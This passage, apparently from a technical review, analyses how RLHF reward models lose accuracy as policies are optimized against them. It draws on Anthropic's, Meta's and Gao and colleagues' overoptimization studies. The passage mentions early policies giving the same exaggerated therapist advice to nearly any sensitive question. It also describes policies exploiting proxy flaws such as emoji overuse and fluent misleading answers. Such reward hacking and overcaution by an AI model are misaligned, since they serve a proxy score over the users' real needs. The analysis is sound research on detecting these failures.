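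Comparing pairs with equal proxy margins works better. Selection on the proxy changes how many pairs have a wide margin, but not how often the proxy is right at a given margin. In the example, the proxy is right on 76% of pairs with the same margin both before and after selection, whereas a worse reward model is right on only 65%. However, this comparison misses any error that raises every answer's score equally, because the error cancels within each pair. It also requires scores to stay on the same scale throughout, which rules out rescaling them at each checkpoint.

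Comparing pairs with equal gold margins helps when the answers have simply become closer in quality, as with Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, whose labelers saw a growing share of near-ties. But it gives a false alarm when the answers were selected by proxy score. In the example, agreement falls from 76% to 68% with an unchanged reward model, because two winners that differ in gold score still have similar proxy scores. With human labels, a small gold margin may also hide a large difference between the answers. Stiennon and colleagues show two summaries of a post about wedding planning on which seven labelers split four to three, although one got the poster's worry wrong and the other was accurate but missed the gist of the post.

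Experimenters can check all proxy margins at once by plotting the proxy's stated probability against how often it is right. If only the spread has changed, the points move along the same curve toward 50%, whereas if the reward model has deteriorated, the curve itself shifts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) applied a similar test to single answers, comparing the reward with an answer key on all 25,600 samples from each training run. Its reward had an expected calibration error of 0.074 on the policy's changing answers, compared with 0.141 for a softmax judge built on the same underlying model. The gap between the reward and the truth stayed flat over training, which is good evidence against deterioration in that run.

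A single calibration number is less informative than the plot. An overconfident proxy makes its largest errors at wide margins, so its calibration error can shrink merely because the answers have become more alike and the margins narrower. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports groups of answers from which the policy could learn little with either reward. Wen and colleagues found that calibration error on test answers barely predicted how well the optimized policies did, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

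Another check is to compare the average scores of whole checkpoints, which can be far apart even when the answers within each checkpoint are nearly tied. In the best-of-16 example, the average proxy score rises by 1.8 standard deviations and the average gold score by 1.2, a ratio of 0.7, as the original correlation predicts. A gold average below this prediction suggests real deterioration, including shared errors that cancel within pairs. But averages are little help in judging whether the proxy can still rank the current policy's answers, which is what further training depends on. Averages can also mislead when each evaluator has its own scale. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* rates checkpoints by Elo, a score computed from wins and losses, on a separate scale for each evaluator, and warns that equal ratings on two such scales don't mean that the evaluators agree on individual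 answers.

Finally, experimenters can pair each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference, as Stiennon and colleagues did. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used the higher-voted of two Reddit stories for each prompt. The reference doesn't change as the policy does, so results from different checkpoints are easier to compare. But as the policy improves, its answers win more of these comparisons. Labelers preferred the final summarization policy to the references about 70% of the time, so a rule that always chose the policy's summary would have agreed with them on about 70% of pairs. A reward model may therefore have a high agreement rate on these pairs even if it can't tell which of two policy answers is better.

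### Whether the cause matters for training

A fall in agreement arguably matters to the optimizer whatever its cause. The optimizer learns from the reward's ranking of the current policy's answers, and if that ranking is right only 61% of the time, the signal is poor. Some common algorithms make near-ties more harmful. GRPO, for example, draws a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If they differ slightly, the division magnifies the differences, so noise among near-identical answers can change the policy as much as a real difference in quality would.

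In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the signal vanishes completely because every answer in a group gets the same reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model both to answer prompts and to write rubrics, the lists of weighted criteria a separate judge used to score the answers. On 100 fixed prompts, the share of groups with equal rewards was 32% at step 200, between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000. The average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

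The objection is right about the immediate effect on training, but the two causes call for different remedies. When a group's rewards are nearly equal, Chen and colleagues' method measures how much the answers vary in wording and meaning. If the answers are alike, it leaves the group out of training. If they vary, it attributes the near-equal rewards to the rubric and saves the group to improve the rubric writer. The method did better on all eight tasks than the strongest alternative that switched between the two kinds of training on a fixed schedule. However, it also changed the timing of the switches, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of sorting the groups.

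Its test can also give the wrong result, because answers that differ in wording may be equally good. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives an example of retraining the reward model in such a case. The answers "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" were both correct, and the reward model scored them 7.469 and 7.719. The retraining method used for comparison in the paper took the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group as winner and loser, so it taught the reward model to widen this gap. Because the answers did not differ in quality, the model could only learn to favor certain phrasings, which a policy can later exploit. The paper's own method compares each answer with a common threshold, here 5.375, and counts both as good.

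A gentler remedy for near-ties is to ignore small score differences. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) groups close scores together and reports that this improved the balance between ignoring meaningless differences and detecting real ones for every reward model it tested. In those tests, two rewards count as equivalent if they differ by less than 10% of the spread in rewards among answers to the same prompt. This tolerance shrinks as the answers become more alike, so it would help little once all of them are nearly tied. More varied sampling, or several labels per pair, would then help more. If the reward model itself has deteriorated, it needs to be retrained on new labels for the current policy's answers, because grouping its scores would only hide the problem.

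## Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2: fresh human labels between training rounds

Anthropic and Meta have both described collecting new human labels every week as their policies changed. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes this for an early Anthropic assistant. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of pairs from the earliest models and 67% of pairs from later policies, although it had trained on both kinds. *Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) gives falling reward model accuracy as the reason for collecting new labels but reports no measurement of it. In a 2026 report on another Meta product, reward models were 8 to 16 points less accurate on the next batch of labels than on their own, and retraining on that batch closed the gap.

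### How Anthropic collected its comparisons

Crowdworkers held text conversations with Anthropic's models and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two answers. In a separate red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one. The team discarded every comparison in which the worker expressed the weakest available preference, so the data contain fewer near-ties than the raw judgments.

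Nearly all the answers came from models with 52 billion parameters. The starting policy was a language model trained to behave as if every conversation began with examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies.

| Data | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Starting policy | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best-of-n from the starting policy, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
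| Online | Policies trained by reinforcement learning, replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The labels were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 test pairs, while the researchers and labelers in OpenAI's summarization study agreed 77% of the time. Anthropic chose its workers for the quality of their writing and conversation, and didn't screen them for agreement.

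### One reward model to train the policy, another to check it

New human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so Bai and colleagues also devised a test that used existing data. They divided the base and rejection-sampling data into two random halves of about 70,000 comparisons and trained a separate reward model on each. The training model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, while the test model scored the policy's answers without influencing them. If the policy learned to exploit quirks that the training model had learned from its half of the data, its score from the test model should fall behind its score from the training model.

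The team ran this test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained every policy against a 52-billion-parameter reward model in one set of runs, and against a reward model of the policy's own size in another. Test models of all seven sizes then scored each policy. Because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, the team subtracted from each model's scores its average on a fixed set of several thousand samples.

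In every run the two scores rose together at first and later diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. In the main example they diverged after about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues give no such number for the other sizes and report only that larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model, while policies of the same sizes trained against the largest reward model scored better.

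That comparison favors the large reward model, since the judge was a model of the same size and training history and may have tended to score the same responses highly. The team's other evidence is that larger test models measured a wider gap in quality between small and large policies. This shows that larger test models distinguish policies better, or at least more confidently, but not that they are harder for a policy to exploit.

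The test score can also fall behind the training score while still rising, so a gap between them doesn't mean that the answers have become worse. The 150,000-sample mark is therefore where the training score begins to overstate progress, and quality may peak well after that. The test compares average scores, so it doesn't measure pairwise agreement.

### Errors that both reward models share

Bai and colleagues call the test inconclusive because the two reward models may fail in the same way. Both models learned from the same crowdworkers' judgments of answers from the same language models, and they differ only in which comparisons happened to fall into each half of the data.

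This test can miss most of the overstatement in the training model's scores. Suppose that reinforcement learning raises the training model's average score by 3 points, of which 1 point comes from better quality, 1.5 points come from an error that both models make, and 0.5 points come from an error that only the training model makes. The test model's average score then rises by 2.5 points. The gap between the two models is 0.5 points, a quarter of the 2 points by which the training model overstates the improvement.

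In a likely example from the paper, crowdworkers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, since the team hadn't expected them to check many facts. A reward model trained on either half of the data could learn to favor such addresses. Fresh comparisons from the same workers wouldn't correct the error, because the workers make it too.

Both halves may also lack examples of a particular kind of mistake. On a separate set of comparisons written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's reward model chose the better answer 86% of the time, but it was confidently wrong in three cases. In each, the better answer admitted ignorance and the worse one was fluent and misleading. One misleading answer, about American presidential elections, gave the wrong number of electors. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer themselves, while the reward model had trained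 only on answers written by language models, so probably neither half contained anything like it.

### Calibration, and accuracy among high-scoring answers

To test calibration, the team held out 35% of the base and rejection-sampling data, grouped the held-out pairs by the gap between their two scores, and plotted how often people preferred the higher-scoring answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data very closely followed the curve that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. One trained on both helpfulness and red-teaming data was slightly underconfident, meaning it was right a little more often than its scores implied.

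When a reward model is well calibrated, developers can use its scores to predict how often people will prefer one answer to another. If the policy's average score rises by 1 point, people should prefer its new answers to the old ones about 73% of the time. But calibration was measured on held-out pairs that resembled the training pairs, and the policy soon scores higher than most of those pairs did.

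Bai and colleagues therefore looked at pairs in which both answers scored above some threshold. The higher the threshold, the less often the reward model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred. They suggest three causes: good answers take more skill to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two answers that both score highly must have similar scores, which is the range restriction described earlier.

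The paper also claims that its reward models become less calibrated at higher scores, citing the calibration plot. That plot sorts pairs by the gap between their scores, whereas the claim is about how high both scores are. The threshold plot selects high-scoring pairs, but it shows only accuracy and doesn't compare it with the reward model's predicted probabilities. The claim may well be true, but its support comes from the split-data test and from the human comparisons of policies described below.

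### Reward and the square root of the KL distance

For much of each training run, the average reward rose in nearly a straight line when Bai and colleagues plotted it against the square root of the KL distance. They explain this by treating the policy as a small change to the starting policy. Write the new policy as π₀ + εv, where v is the direction in which probability moves between answers and ε is the size of the move. Then

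gain in average reward = ε × Σ v(y) r(y)

KL ≈ (ε²/2) × Σ v(y)²/π₀(y)

Doubling ε doubles the gain and quadruples the KL distance, so the gain grows in proportion to √KL. This holds only if the starting policy isn't already optimized for this reward, because otherwise a small change would barely affect the average.

The same formulas give a limit on the slope. The most efficient change to the policy shifts probability toward each answer in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, for a gain of s√(2 × KL), where s is the standard deviation of the rewards under the starting policy. If the rewards are normally distributed, no policy can gain more at any KL. Best-of-16 comes close, gaining 1.77 standard deviations when the limit is 1.92. Bai and colleagues had guessed that their straight line might be this kind of upper bound.

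Under this relation, each further point of reward takes more nats than the last. The second point takes three times as many as the first. But the line describes only the proxy's scores, which can stay on it whether or not people agree that the answers are improving.

Anthropic's KL penalty barely constrained the policy. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. Keeping the reward model accurate depended much more on training it with labels for the answers the policy had begun to write.

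### A new policy and new labels every week

The split-data test and the results for high-scoring pairs led the team to suspect that its reward models had seen too few good answers. A policy trained to get high scores should produce such answers, so the team had crowdworkers compare answers from its best policies. It added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch, and repeated the cycle. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so the team deployed several snapshots at once, from different stages of training and different weeks.

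The final reward model, trained on all the data, agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out base pairs, 70% of rejection-sampling pairs and 67% of online pairs. If the team held out 5% of the online data, as it usually did elsewhere, the 67% figure comes from about 1,100 pairs and has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of distinguishing among better answers, and the formulas for range restriction suggest that this alone could explain it. Best-of-16 selection would lower an unchanged reward model's agreement with people from 74% to 65%, below both later figures. The calculation is only a guide, because the team selected answers with an earlier reward model than the one it tested, some pairs contain answers from two different models, and the crowdworkers changed over the project.

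Crowdworkers also compared snapshots from the final training run, which directly measures agreement at the level of whole checkpoints. The team expressed the results as Elo scores, on which 174 points correspond to a 1-point difference in reward. The scores based on crowdworkers' preferences rose substantially during training, but much less than the reward model predicted.

Much of this discrepancy disappeared when the team scored the conversations used in the human comparisons. The original reward measurements came from training, where the policy wrote only the final answer in a conversation that other models had produced. In the human comparisons, the snapshots had also written the assistant's earlier turns. Recalculating the Elo scores from the reward model's choice on each pair, instead of its average scores, made little further difference.

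The remainder may include real errors by the reward model, but neither calculation isolates them. Suppose that a calibrated reward model prefers the later snapshot's answer by 4 points on half of the pairs and the earlier snapshot's answer by 2 points on the other half. The average gap of 1 point predicts that people will choose the later snapshot 73% of the time, but the average of the predicted probabilities, 98% and 12%, is only 55%. Counting which answer the reward model prefers in each pair distorts the prediction differently, because a 51% preference counts as much as a 99% one. Averaging the predicted probabilities would have been a fairer test.

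A controlled experiment supports the use of fresh data. The team trained one policy with 44,000 base comparisons and another with 44,000 comparisons split equally among base, rejection-sampling and online data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. Each run also took its prompts from its own comparison data, so some of the benefit may have come from the prompts. The experiment measured the quality of the policies but not how accurately each reward model ranked their answers.

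New labels help only if they cover the answers the policy is moving toward. Earlier in the project, policies answered almost any sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as seeing a therapist. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range covered by the red-teaming data. Crowdworkers had always continued red-teaming conversations with the more harmful answer, so the data contained little information about how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. The team eased the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to have workers choose the best answer to harmful requests in future.

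### Llama 2: accuracy depends on how strongly people prefer an answer

Meta worked on a larger scale for *Llama 2*, collecting about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and rated how much better the chosen answer was. Meta kept the near-ties that Anthropic had thrown out. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, and used them to produce five successive versions of the chat model.

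The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs on which each reward model agreed with the annotators.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety model on safety pairs | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |

Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on the mix of ratings. In a hypothetical batch with 30% of pairs rated "significantly better", 30% "better", 25% "slightly better" and 15% near-ties, the helpfulness model would agree with annotators on 68% of pairs. If the shares shifted to 10%, 20%, 35% and 35%, agreement would fall to 62% with no change in the reward model.

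Over Meta's 14 batches, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Meta explains that annotators found it harder to choose between two answers as the chat model improved. But Meta also asked annotators to move from simple prompts to more complex ones, and it deliberately collected longer conversations over time. Harder prompts might also produce more near-ties, if both answers are equally bad, so the shift alone can't show how much the chat model improved.

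### What Meta's calibration plot measures

*Llama 2* reports that its reward models were well calibrated, but it uses the term in a different sense, to mean that answers people rated higher got higher reward scores on average. Three annotators rated single answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and Meta plotted the average reward score for each rating. This kind of calibration is useful for scoring one answer at a time, but the plot doesn't test whether the reward model's stated probabilities are accurate.

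Meta's training method even tends to distort those probabilities. Its loss requires the preferred answer to win by a margin m, which is larger when annotators expressed a stronger preference:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

If 80% of annotators would prefer the same answer in a pair, and the margin is 1 whichever answer they choose, the score gap that minimizes this loss is about 2.15, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a probability of 90%. In Meta's tests, adding a margin raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to as much as 80.7% but pushed scores toward the extremes. Meta noted that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes and recommended more work on calibration.

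### A reason for new labels, but no measurement

Before training each new version of the chat model, Meta collected comparisons of answers from the latest version. Meta said it did this because reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution". *Llama 2* cites earlier work for this claim but doesn't report an older reward model's accuracy on a newer batch. Its plot of accuracy over successive batches shows only that reward models improved as they trained on more data.

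Meta could have measured how quickly accuracy fell by running each week's reward model on the following week's test set. It set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing, enough to estimate accuracy on one batch with a standard error of 1.5 points.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) makes the claim plausible. It found that reward models lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and answers, and that unfamiliar answers had the larger effect. That effect is relevant here because reinforcement learning changes the answers, but the study doesn't show how much accuracy Meta's reward models would have lost in a week.

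Meta did check for overoptimization in other ways. It scored its models with a second reward model, trained on various public datasets, and saw no divergence from its own reward models. It suggested that regular updates might explain this. Those datasets came from other annotators, so this check was less exposed to shared errors than Anthropic's comparison of reward models trained on random halves of its data. Meta also had GPT-4 compare its assistant with ChatGPT, and GPT-4 preferred Meta's latest version more than 60% of the time, a smaller lead than Meta's reward models gave it.

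### Accuracy batch by batch in a Meta chat product

Laboratories rarely publish the data needed for such measurements. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The most detailed published figures are in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators judged which answers were more engaging, and Meta added each new batch of comparisons to the training data for its reward models.

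Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on four batches from late 2024. The first number in each cell is the percentage agreement on "static" pairs, where annotators judged the last answer in a recorded conversation. The second is for "interactive" pairs, where annotators chatted with the character themselves.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September 23 batch | October 18 batch | November 18 batch | December 29 batch |
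|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October 18 | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November 18 | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December 29 | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

On static pairs, each reward model's agreement was 11 to 16 points lower on the next batch than on the latest batch it was trained on. On interactive pairs it was 8 to 13 points lower, which left two of the three reward models close to chance. Nie and colleagues don't state how many pairs each batch contained, but even with only 500 pairs per batch, five of the six drops would exceed three standard errors.

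Greater similarity between the paired answers can't explain the drops, because a reward model retrained on the new batch did 12 to 17 points better on that batch than the older model. The pairs contained learnable preferences that the older model hadn't learned. The report doesn't describe how the team separated test pairs from training pairs within a batch. If the two sets share conversations or prompts, some of the improvement may be memorization, which would weaken this evidence.

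Llama 2's final reward model was about as accurate on the newest batch as on the oldest. Anthropic's final reward model was 7 points less accurate on its newest data, even though it had been trained on that data. Harder pairs may therefore explain much of the decline at Anthropic, while Meta's older reward models hadn't learned to judge the newer pairs.

It is less clear that policy optimization made the new pairs unfamiliar. The September reward model's accuracy fell by 15 points on the October batch and then stayed nearly level, but it should have kept falling with each later batch if the policy had moved steadily away from its starting point. This looks more like a difference between any two batches than a gradual drift. Users' conversations changed from month to month, the product gained image generation, and the compared answers came from a pool of models and from prompts that rewrote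 existing answers. Nie and colleagues kept the annotation guidelines as consistent as they could but didn't measure the KL distance between versions. Simulations such as *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) avoid changes in the labeling standard by replacing the labelers with a fixed gold reward model.

Noisy labels can also hide changes in accuracy. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged every pair. Training on their unanimous judgments raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on test pairs where all three agreed. On test pairs with one randomly chosen label each, accuracy stayed at 59.0%, so a laboratory that collected only one label per pair would have missed the improvement.

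### When two reward models disagreed about a new version

As in Anthropic's split-data test, Nie and colleagues used two reward models trained on different data, one on conversations from Meta's internal testing and the other on conversations with the public. They tracked how often the reward models preferred each new version's answers to the previous version's. For version 12, the win rate was 70.7% on public conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. When Meta tested this version on randomly selected users for a week, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and the share of users who engaged barely changed.

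Meta concluded that it had overoptimized the policy. It began to treat a large difference between the two win rates as a warning and decided that neither should exceed 65%. The next three versions stayed within that limit and increased engagement again. One failure and three successes are weak evidence for an exact threshold. Meta also judged these versions by engagement, which can rise without the answers becoming better for users.

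Not all of this product's unwanted habits came from the reward model. Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions. In a later test, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so adding them couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which Nie and colleagues attribute to the policy imitating emojis earlier in the conversation.

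Meta also tested whether newer prompts helped. It trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The policy trained on recent prompts produced 10.6% more engagement per active user. Anthropic added new prompts and new labels together in its controlled experiment, so the newer prompts may explain part of the improvement it credited to online data.

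## Gold reward model experiments: when a higher proxy score stops meaning higher quality

Gao and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of policy optimization by using a fixed gold reward model in place of labelers. They found that the average gold score first rises and then falls as optimization continues, following curves that are described well by two fitted parameters. The curves show when the proxy starts giving higher scores to worse policies, but not how often it correctly ranks two answers from the same optimized policy. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the best gold score a proxy can deliver grows very slowly with the amount of preference data.

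### A reward model in place of the labelers

The starting policies were GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained to imitate human-written answers to a wide range of instructions, as it had for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. The gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team excluded two smaller proxies, which barely beat chance.

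In most experiments, Gao and colleagues optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. For best-of-n, they drew one large pool of answers to each prompt and averaged the winner's score over all subsets of size n, which is much less noisy than drawing new answers for each n. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold score of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation.

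### Two curves and their peaks

With d = √KL, these formulas fit the average gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β how quickly further optimization erodes it. Each method and each proxy has its own values.

The team found the formulas by trying several on its own data, so a good fit to that data is weak evidence for them. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because the team chose it from results up to n = 1,000, or 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning wasn't tested as strictly, and it can't hold near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. A version with log(1 + d) has a finite slope there but was worse at predicting scores at larger distances.

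Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d at the peak = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so

d at the peak = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β × exp(α/β − 1)

As an invented example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or n ≈ 1,400. The curve is nearly flat around this peak. The gold score is 1.2 at both 4 nats (n ≈ 150) and 9 nats (n ≈ 22,000), so a developer could miss the best n by a factor of ten and lose only about 0.05 in gold score. The gold score returns to its starting level at 25 nats, four times the KL distance of the peak.

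For reinforcement learning, α = 1 and β = 0.4 give a peak gold score of 1.8 at d = 4.5, or a KL distance of about 20 nats. The two examples aren't comparable, because in the actual experiments reinforcement learning gained less than best-of-n at the same distance. Without a KL penalty, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In this example, the gold score would fall back to zero after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to peak.

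Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the reinforcement learning peak from 20 nats to 41, so a small error in the fit can produce a large error in the predicted stopping point.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways the gold score can change as best-of-n and similar methods optimize harder against the proxy: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The gold score has at most one turning point if gold quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which is a plausible assumption for most reward models. The paper's theorem omits this condition and covers any bounded gold score, which is too general. For example, if the average gold score at the proxy's percentile u were 1 + sin(log(−log u)), the best-of-n average would rise and fall repeatedly as n grew.

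### What happens to agreement at the peak

Suppose that the average proxy score keeps rising throughout. Before the gold peak, the proxy and the gold model both prefer the later of two neighboring checkpoints. After the peak, the proxy still prefers the later one and the gold model the earlier one. Checkpoint-level agreement between neighbors therefore switches from always right to always wrong at the peak. (Best-of-n has no checkpoints, but values of n can take their place.)

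When two policies are farther apart, the proxy ranks them correctly until later in optimization. In the best-of-n example, it correctly ranks the policy at 9 nats above the policy at 1 nat, although the gold reward peaks between them. It also correctly ranks the optimized policy above the starting policy up to 25 nats. A developer who only checks whether the current policy beats the original could therefore miss a long decline in gold reward.

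Gao and colleagues report average scores, and they give no pairwise agreement on optimized answers. For an idealized optimizer, however, the gold curve does reveal something about it. Consider a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(λr(y)), where r is the proxy score. This is the exact optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 1/λ (the penalty coefficient, not the β in the fitted curves). Differentiating its average gold score g with respect to λ gives

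rate of change of the average gold score = Cov(g, r)

where the covariance is taken over that policy's own answers to a prompt. The average gold score therefore rises as long as the proxy and gold scores are positively correlated within the policy, and it peaks when the correlation reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues use this condition to find the best stopping point for a softened version of best-of-n. For ordinary best-of-n their condition is nearly the same, with the logarithm of the proxy's percentile in place of its score.

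If the scores are also jointly normal, zero correlation means 50% agreement on within-policy pairs. Agreement would be above chance while the gold score is rising and below chance once it falls. By this reasoning, the 62.3% agreement in OpenAI's summarization study suggests that its final policy had not passed the peak in gold score. But PPO may not follow the path of the ideal optimizer. It may introduce a flaw into every answer, which would lower the average gold score but not affect the proxy's comparison of two answers, since both share the flaw.

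The answer selected for a single prompt can change repeatedly as n grows. For one riddle in the paper, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters selected seven different answers in turn.

| n at which the answer first appears | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
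| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy and the gold model rank 15 of the 21 pairs the same way, although the gold score drops sharply between n = 10 and n = 100. Each pair compares winners at different n, so these aren't within-policy pairs, and one riddle is weak evidence about the average. The gold model is also wrong here, since it scores the sponge, the usual solution, below the pothole.

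### Proxy size, data, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies allowed more optimization and higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across proxies and let only β fall as size increased. The early gain was therefore about the same for every proxy, but it eroded more slowly with larger ones.

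More data also raised the gold scores, though the pattern in the coefficients was less clean. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Averaged over proxy sizes, the test loss was 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons, barely below the 0.693 of random guessing, and 0.655 after training on 8,000. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave 0.684, so the proxies needed new examples, not just more training steps. Larger proxies didn't need noticeably less data to pass this threshold, but the team notes that other OpenAI results contradicted this finding, so it may be specific to the setup.

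The team compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This suggests that a larger policy doesn't exploit the proxy faster, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Training settled at a smaller distance from the starting policy, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty. The proxy score was higher with the penalty, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. If a penalty is generally equivalent to stopping early, the separate runs in OpenAI's summarization study, each with a different penalty, roughly match successive stages of a single long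 run. However, Gao and colleagues tested the equivalence with only one policy size and one proxy size, and they warn that it may depend heavily on the training settings.

They also used the reinforcement learning formula to estimate the value of fresh labels. Suppose that developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a new proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

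d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the rounds add βd log k. Retraining reduces the loss that β describes but leaves α unchanged. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because it breaks down at very short distances. In simulations with up to four rounds, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that gains shrank after the third for most methods and that a little overoptimization always remained.

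### Why KL distance can't compare the two optimizers

Reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and it reached its peak at a larger KL distance. Some of that KL comes from changes that don't affect quality. For example, if training makes every answer open with a greeting that only 1 in 150 answers had before, this adds log 150 ≈ 5 nats, as much as best-of-400, without making the answers any better. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, and each step can add incidental changes like this, whereas best-of-n changes the policy only by selecting on the proxy score, so little of its KL comes from such changes.

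Newer experiments in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) confirm the difference. The paper calculates the highest average reward that any policy could achieve at a given KL distance, on one summarization task and one safety task. Best-of-n came close to this limit at every distance, with n as high as 10,000, while PPO and GRPO stayed far below it even after extensive tuning. The experiments measured the same reward that the policies were optimizing, so they show how much reward each method gained at a given KL distance, not whether the answers were better.

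The same work disputes that the best possible gain is proportional to √KL. It proves that this gain equals the penalty coefficient times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the starting policy to the optimized one and one in the opposite direction. If the rewards are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the gain is proportional to √KL. For other distributions, this relationship is only approximate.

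Proxy score is a better basis for comparing the two optimizers, since both optimize it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. Proxy score is still an imperfect measure, because adding a KL penalty raised it without improving the gold score.

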